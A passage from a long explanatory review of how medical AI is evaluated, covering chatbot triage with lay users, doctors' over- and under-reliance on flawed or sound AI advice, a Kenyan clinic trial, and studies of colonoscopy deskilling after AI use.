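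Results from simulated patients also depend heavily on how the patients are designed. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a 2026 study of six models, found that ordinary simulated conversations changed diagnostic accuracy by no more than six percentage points compared with single questions. Accuracy fell markedly when the researchers gave the simulated patients cognitive biases. Such a test can show that a chatbot is vulnerable to a certain kind of patient, but finding out how common those patients are requires data from real people.

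### Imagined symptoms and old models

The participants in the UK study were not ill and received £2.25 each, so they had little reason to keep asking questions until they were sure. Real patients have more at stake and can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they lie down. But the participants had every important symptom in writing, while a sick person has to notice and remember them. It is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse overall. The ten scenarios also mostly described common conditions, and results could differ for rare ones.

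The age of the models is a bigger reason for doubt. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and later models answer medical questions more accurately. heise online's *Medicine* reports MedQA scores of 97.4% for a Gemini model and 94.2% for GPT-5.2. But the three older models also did well on exam questions, and that did not help their users. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit.

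Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the study with current models, so it is not known whether the gap has narrowed. A Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could help answer this. It enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025, according to its registry record. Participants answered a medical question unaided, then again after using either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, according to the listing on Veeva's trials site. The results do not seem to be public yet.

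The evidence about missing symptoms is better, and it suggests that chatbot design can help a lot. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States described real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots generally do. The other four asked follow-up questions to get more information, and their accuracy was on average 27.57% higher. A case counted as correct if the chatbot's five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a health professional.

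This was a much more realistic test than an imagined scenario, but fewer than one participant in ten reported a diagnosis, and some of those who did may already have known it when they described their symptoms. The researchers, who worked at Google, scored the chatbot's list rather than the user's decision. A user who reads five suggestions still has to choose between them, which participants in the UK study did badly.

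Ordinary chatbots may still need to be told to ask questions before giving advice. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted cases. In one case, the patient opens with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together point to a life-threatening emergency. All three models replied with home-care advice for food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication.

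In nine of the 12 combinations of model and case, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. This happened in none of them after the researchers added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication at the start. The models corrected most of the dangerous plans that patients mentioned later, such as going to sleep, so the main danger is to someone who reads the first few lines and closes the chat. The experiment involved no human users, and its four cases were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they cannot show how often it happens.

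People may not mind the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a structured Google chatbot with a plain one among 802 adults preparing to see a doctor. People abandoned about two in five conversations in both groups, so the structure did not make them more likely to quit. At that rate, many users will never see advice that comes only at the end of an interview.

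Physicians can catch problems when they monitor a chatbot's conversations with patients. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which physicians monitored every conversation. No conversation met the preset safety criteria for stopping it, but the physicians stepped in to correct or add something in up to six. The study had no control group. People who use a chatbot at home also don't have a physician monitoring the conversation.

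### What to measure before release

A developer should measure accuracy on the same cases at three points: the model's advice when it has all the facts, its advice in conversation with a real user, and the user's final decision. If accuracy drops sharply once the model has to get the facts from a user, it should ask better questions, and if the sharp drop comes between the conversation and the decision, its advice should be shorter or clearer. A better interface will not fix the problem if the model is wrong even with all the facts. The final decision should carry the most weight because it is what affects the patient.

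The test also needs a control group that uses ordinary sources. Without one, the UK study would have shown that about 43% of people using chatbots chose the right action, but not that people using search engines did about as well. The possible improvement may be modest. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a systematic review, found that models working alone judged urgency correctly in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 44% to 49%, a developer would need about 1,560 answers per group, assuming that the answers are independent.

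Evaluations should report separate error rates for advice that is too relaxed and advice that is too cautious, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. Overly relaxed advice can delay urgent treatment, while overly cautious advice fills emergency departments with people who do not need them.

Even these error rates depend on the format of the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies, based on four cases with 16 variations each. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic version of the four cases to six other models. The error rate was 17% with the original exam-style instructions, which required a letter from A to D, but 50% when the models replied in ordinary prose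 to a patient-style message.

Every error in the prose replies was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". Many prose replies also made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. Only a test with users, not rescoring, can show whether a frightened person who read such a reply would go to hospital.

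User satisfaction surveys and expert review cannot replace each other. In the study by Tan and colleagues, the structured chatbot did better than the plain one in both user surveys and clinicians' reviews of the conversations. But the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so a high rating from clinicians did not reliably indicate that the patient felt prepared. Neither rating measured whether the patient made a better decision.

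The participants should also resemble the people who will use the chatbot. In the German experiment, participants were about 31 on average, and more than half had a degree. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2006 report that 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. People who struggle with medical information may have the most trouble describing their symptoms and picking the right suggestion out of a long reply, so a developer should report results for this group separately.

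It is sensible to start with imagined scenarios because a wrong answer hurts nobody. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once a chatbot succeeds in these. Before that, simulated patients can be a cheap way to find faults while the design is still easy to change, as prototypes are for medical devices. Also as with medical devices, a major update calls for a new test with users, since it can change how many questions the chatbot asks and how it words its advice.

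## Doctors given wrong AI suggestions and doctors who ignore right ones

Doctors know which symptoms matter and can often recognise an answer that makes no sense, so they should be better than the public at using an AI's advice. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors advice in *planted-error studies*, where they insert known mistakes into a system's output and count how many users catch them. A good system makes so few mistakes of its own that a researcher might otherwise have to watch thousands of cases to see how doctors respond to them. Planting makes the mistakes common enough to study, and the researchers already know which advice is wrong.

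The share of wrong advice that users follow measures over-reliance, and the share of right advice they reject measures under-reliance. In the earlier formula for harm, the over-reliance rate is roughly 1 − d, the chance that an error goes undetected.

### How one accuracy figure hides both rates

Suppose three doctors each see the same 100 cases and the AI is right in 80 of them (the numbers are invented). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a doctor who rejects the AI's advice gets the case right exactly when the advice is wrong.

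| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Right advice rejected | 0 of 80 (0%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Correct final answers | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three doctors are 80% accurate. A accepts every suggestion, while B catches every error but rejects a quarter of the good advice. A lecture on the dangers of AI might help A but make B worse. If the hospital then bought an AI that was right in 95% of cases, and the doctors didn't change their habits, A's accuracy would rise to 95% and B's would fall to about 76%. A would look like the best doctor of the three despite still accepting every wrong suggestion.

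A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong suggestion may not have been influenced by it, because the two can make the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in some, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden, after statistical adjustment. So about 70% of the matches with visible suggestions would have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

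Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the doctor's own answer first and then counting only the decisions that the advice could have changed. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions unaided, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could revise their own. The wrong suggestions were the AI's own mistakes rather than planted errors.

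Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they reconsidered their answers with the AI. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 decisions (35.7%). When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 (35.4%). The overall 12-point gain does not reveal either problem. Some of that gain may have come simply from reconsidering the question, since no group did so without the AI.

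### Radiologists and a pretend AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

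| Experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Experience made a large difference only when suggestions were wrong. When they were right, the three experience groups were within three points of each other, so a test with a flawless AI would not have shown that beginners were less safe than veterans.

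Nobody in this experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% compares wrong advice with right advice and probably exaggerates the damage relative to having no AI. A Swedish experiment shows how large that exaggeration can be. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 pictures of eardrums, first without advice and then with suggestions from a made-up AI that was wrong about three of the pictures.

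| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pictures with right suggestions | 67% correct | 83% correct |
| 3 pictures with wrong suggestions | 41% correct | 25% correct |

The wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 16 points. Comparing only the right-hand figures, as in the mammography experiment, would give a gap of 58 points, because correct suggestions also raised accuracy and the three pictures with wrong suggestions were harder to begin with.

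Sixteen points is still serious harm. In 322 decisions, participants were right before they saw a wrong suggestion, and in 174 of these (54%) their final answer was wrong. Participants also ignored a lot of right advice, though the paper's figures conflict on how much. Overall accuracy with the AI is 70% when calculated from the table of individual decisions, but 75% in the text. Depending on where the error is, participants who started with a wrong answer failed to benefit from right advice between a third and a half of the time.

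An AI can also mislead by marking nothing. In an eye-tracking study reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They also looked less closely at these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The sample was small, but the study compared AI-aided with unaided reading, so the fall in detection is better evidence of harm from the AI's mistakes than the seemingly larger falls in the mammography experiment.

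It is less certain whether long experience protects doctors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 19 to 7 out of 30. Very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable with or without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so the contrast with the mammography result may be due to a few individuals.

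The pretend AI in the mammography experiment was wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is far more often than systems in clinical use, and its mistakes harmed nobody. A good AI can help on balance even if radiologists follow many of its mistakes. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants that Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI group had no more cancers between screening rounds than the usual-reading group.

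### Trained doctors and flawed ChatGPT advice

Training is an obvious remedy for over-reliance. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. They could use ordinary reference sources and could read or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

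The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive ChatGPT's recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 received recommendations without planted errors. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. The average score was 73.3% in the group given planted errors and 84.9% in the other group.

These percentages are scores for reasoning. Under the plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving evidence for and against each, naming the one they thought most likely and proposing sensible next steps. The scores for the most likely diagnosis alone were 76.1% and 90.5%.

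The two averages differ by 11.6 points, but the trial's main result is an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is a statistical model's estimate of the gap if the two groups were otherwise alike. With 22 people in each group, random assignment can easily put somewhat stronger doctors in one of them. The adjustment widened the gap by 2.4 points, which suggests that the doctors given flawed advice would have scored slightly higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice.

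Both figures are averages over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well in the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in each case that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

The comparison group received error-free AI advice, which no available system can provide. The trial therefore shows that errors in the advice do harm, but it cannot show whether doctors do worse with an AI that is wrong half the time than with no AI, because the correct advice may have offset some of the harm. The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison. Errors still misled doctors who had twenty hours of training, but the training may have helped them resist some errors.

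An earlier trial suggests that doctors can also get little from good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions, clung to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial did not test these explanations.

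### Warning lights made from second opinions

The Pakistani team then tried to reduce over-reliance by adding cues to the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. This time both groups received the flawed advice, but one group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a percentage with a traffic light that rated the recommendation for each case. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

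The team describes the cues as a "behavioral nudge", a change in presentation that encourages people to think more carefully. But the traffic light also gave the physicians new information. Its rating was the average from three language models made by different developers. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red when this average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only when it was 100%, and orange in between. A physician who distrusted ChatGPT whenever the light was red could have scored higher without thinking harder about the patient.

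Much, perhaps most, of the gain could therefore have come from the second opinions. The trial had only two groups, so it cannot separate the effects. A third group could have received the same ratings in a plain sentence without colours, and a fourth only a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The 7.6-point gain also covers all six cases, so the lights may have helped partly by reassuring physicians about the three correct recommendations.

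Asking three more models costs little, and a hospital may not mind why the lights work, but it should find out whether they would also work on ordinary errors. Researchers planted the errors in this test, and another model may find planted errors easy to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake by itself, other models trained on similar text may well agree with it, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong answer.

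The 7.6 points and the earlier 14.0 are not directly comparable, so they don't show that the lights undo half of the damage. Under the registered plans, naming the best diagnosis earned 2 points in the first trial and 18 in the second, while most other items stayed at 1 or 2. The second trial also used a newer model.

### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

The experiments so far used written cases, pictures or simulated patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The staff were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave 52 of them an AI tool called AI Consult, while 51 worked without it. The officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients between April and July 2025.

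AI Consult used GPT-4o to read the patient's record as the officer filled it in. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one, along with its advice. Officers did not have to ask for the advice or follow it.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant.

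The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour the AI, possibly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the control group 401, while at Pipeline the AI group saw 90 and the control group 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw comparison would be biased against the AI. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

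Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were clearly more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the documentation rather than the care.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424 (91.8% combined). They rated it as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 cases and were neutral about the other 40. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of the officers' decisions (71.6%) clinically unjustified.

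The officers acted on at least part of the advice in more than three-quarters of cases, so "ignored" is too strong a word for most of these decisions. Even if every complete refusal was unjustified, refusals account for only 232 of the 716 decisions, and in the other 484 or more the officer had followed some or all of the advice. For instance, an officer might change a prescription as an alert recommends but leave out the blood test.

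The 71.6% also depends on the panel's view of what an officer should have done. The officer had the patient in the room and may have known things that were missing from the record, such as what the patient could afford. The panel rated both the advice and the response to it, and doctors who have just approved an alert may judge an officer who departed from it harshly. "Mostly" appropriate advice may also contain a part that an officer is right to leave out. Still, these explanations would have to account for hundreds of decisions, so under-reliance was probably common.

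We cannot tell from the trial whether fewer treatments would have failed if the officers had followed more of the alerts. Advice can be safe and appropriate without changing outcomes within two weeks, especially for the many patients who would have recovered anyway.

The same clinics had already struggled to get officers to consult the AI, which in an earlier version gave advice only when they pressed a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that staff used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits in 2024, although use rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. They tended to skip it when a case looked familiar, which is also when a doctor is least likely to suspect a mistake. When staff rated the AI's responses, 99.5% of the ratings were positive. Showing advice automatically, as in the later trial, reaches officers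 who never ask for it but does not make them act on it.

### Why doctors do both

The first Pakistani trial and the Kenyan trial both used GPT-4o and overlapped in the summer of 2025. Doctors in the Pakistani trial followed bad advice, while clinicians in the Kenyan trial neglected good advice. The trиal designs explain part of this difference. Qazi and colleagues made half of the advice wrong for one group, which gave those doctors many chances to over-rely on it. In Kenya, only about 4% of the reviewed alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, so clinicians had little bad advice to follow. The dermatology study could detect both problems and found them at almost the same rate among the same doctors.

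Effort may explain some of the rest, since the common error in both settings is the one that takes less work. Accepting a ready-made diagnosis saves work for a doctor with a written case and a time limit. A red alert creates work for a clinical officer halfway through a consultation that typically lasts 11 minutes, because the officer may need to ask more questions, order a test or rethink the plan. This explanation is plausible, but neither trial varied the effort while keeping the advice the same.

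Doctors also respond to signs that the advice is well supported. Chanda and colleagues asked theirs to judge whether each source the AI cited supported its answer:

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the cited sources seemed to support the AI's answer, the doctors mostly accepted it, whether it was right or wrong. When the sources didn't seem to support it, the doctors resisted nearly all of the wrong answers but also two-thirds of the right ones. A source about the right disease can look convincing without containing the fact needed to answer the question. The sample for wrong advice is small. Causation could also run the other way, since doctors who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have read the sources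 more generously. An experiment that randomly assigned good and poor citations would settle the direction of causation.

Past false alarms also affect whether doctors heed alerts. Sánchez describes a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for which about 88% of alerts were false, so dismissing them was understandable. That reason does not apply to the Kenyan red alerts, most of which were sound, but attitudes towards AI in general may have played a part there. According to the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), clinicians' existing attitudes influenced how readily they accepted AI recommendations in 10 of 11 studies.

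Seeing patients' results may not teach doctors when to trust an AI system. In experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as especially sensitive to a treatment. Physicians gave those patients the treatment more often and rated it as more effective for them, even though the recoveries they saw showed no difference. Most kept to the AI's classification even when the treatment worked for nobody.

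Asking doctors how much they trust an AI will not reveal whether they accept its wrong suggestions either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

There is less evidence from ordinary work, and it is mixed. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* describes a pilot of 100 hospital admissions. Junior doctors edited AI-drafted summaries less than summaries written by physicians, even though senior doctors found more mistakes in the AI drafts. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) found no sign that specialists copied an AI's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could not reliably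 tell their notes from those of colleagues without the AI.

Hospitals cannot fix both problems by telling doctors to trust AI more or to trust it less, because either message reduces one error and increases the other. They need cues that help doctors tell right advice from wrong, as the traffic lights may have done, and they need to decide which error to tackle first. In the dermatology study, doctors kept 61 wrong answers despite right advice from the AI (under-reliance) and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice (over-reliance). The two errors occurred at equal rates, but under-reliance produced more of them because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. As models improve, under-reliance will make up an even larger share. But 17 new errors could still do more harm than 61 missed corrections if the new errors are missed cancers and the corrections concern mild rashes.

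## Colonoscopy: skill after the AI is switched off

Doctors need skill to catch an AI's mistakes and to work when the AI is unavailable, but using AI every day may erode that skill. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, gives the example of a cyber-attack that disables the software. A doctor may also move to a hospital without the system. In the earlier formula for harm, deskilling lowers d, because a less skilled doctor notices fewer of the AI's errors. It can also lower r, because recovery often means doing the task by hand.

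Colonoscopy allows a direct test of Bainbridge's concern about fading skills because doctors routinely record what they find and some work both with and without AI.

### What the software does and how doctors are scored

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly pulling the camera back. The endoscopist is mainly looking for adenomas, growths that are not cancer but can turn into it. Polyp-detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The endoscopist decides whether each boxed area is a polyp and whether to remove it.

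The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

The adenoma detection rate is an imperfect measure of skill. One adenoma counts as much as five, so an endoscopist who gets careless after finding the first keeps the same score. A tiny adenoma also counts as much as a dangerous one. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) discusses two trials in patients with positive stool tests, where the extra growths found with AI were mostly low-risk. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown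 that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

The rate also depends on who the patients are. In the Polish study described next, endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. If a clinic starts seeing younger patients, its rate will fall even if its doctors' skill hasn't changed.

### A six-point fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. The software then switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, when the endoscopists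 were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000. After adjustment for differences between patients, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

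A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the AI from anything else that changed that winter. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and eligible procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested to the Science Media Centre that heavier workloads could have lowered detection. However, the study counted only diagnostic procedures, and the endoscopists were no longer doing screening colonoscopies, so their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic procedures did. A change in patients seems at least as plausible an explanation. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex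 do not capture, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

The fall was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists. Among the 14 men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. At the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, detection fell by 12 points. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the large falls. It explains the overall fall less well, because detection fell at all four centres.

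The results on days with AI are the most puzzling. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, a comparison of 48 randomised trials, estimates that the software used in Poland raises the adenoma detection rate by 26% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, the Polish rate with AI should have been about 36%. It was 25.3%, lower than before the centres had AI. Either the endoscopists had become worse even with the software's help, or something else, such as a change in patients, was reducing detection on all days.

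Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If using AI makes endoscopists worse without it, the comparison groups in those trials may have done unusually badly. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each comparison group had used AI before.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over decades, and Osmani suggested that the endoscopists might instead have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on, as if waiting for it to point out polyps. Someone who keeps that habit when the AI is off will miss more polyps even if their skill is intact, but a habit may be much easier to reverse than a lost skill.

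### No clear fall in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, in a study planned in advance. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven were less experienced. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

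The experienced group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Neither change was statistically significant. The Polish endoscopists also had long experience, so this group makes the fairest comparison:

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| What counted as success | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
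| Exposure to AI | About three months; about 39 counted procedures each | Several months; about 181 procedures each |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | On days without AI, while AI was in use on other days | After the removal of AI |
| Unaided detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Unaided detection later | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

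The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. The lower end of the confidence interval for its odds ratio, 0.76, corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a fall of roughly two to five percentage points is compatible with both. A test of the difference between the two odds ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is only suggestive evidence that the studies disagree.

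The Norwegian odds ratio adjusts for differences between endoscopists but not for differences between patients, and the mix of patients changed. Patients having check-ups after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% of the experienced group's patients at the start to 8.0% at the end, and were largely replaced by patients with symptoms. About half of the check-up patients had a polyp of the required size, compared with about a quarter of those with symptoms. This shift alone would lower detection by about 0.8 percentage points, which is most of the 1.1-point fall. The best guess from the Norwegian data is therefore little or no lasting loss of skill, but it is uncertain because there were only six experienced endoscopists, three of whom improved and three of whom got worse.

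The studies' results could differ because they measured different outcomes. If endoscopists had become worse only at spotting the smallest growths, the Polish measure would fall, but the Norwegian one might not, because it excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. Such a loss would matter less to patients. Consistent with this, the Polish endoscopists found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, with 0.062 per procedure before AI and 0.063 after. But they found only about 90 in total, so the study could have missed a real change.

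Pedersen and colleagues prefer an explanation based on timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling could fade once endoscopists stop using AI.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Procedures with and without AI continued side by side, as in Poland, but detection without AI did not decline. The study analysed 4,712 procedures by 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study was not randomised, and the endoscopists may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

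### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

A trainee who has always had AI may never develop a skill that an experienced endoscopist can lose. This is harder to detect than skill loss because the trainee has no earlier, better performance to compare with, so researchers need a comparison group that learns without AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran such an experiment with 52 programmers, most of whom had at least four years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the complete solution, while the others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

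Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is slightly smaller, at about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers most need to check an AI's work. During the tasks, a typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to work out how to fix them, while a typical programmer with AI ran into one.

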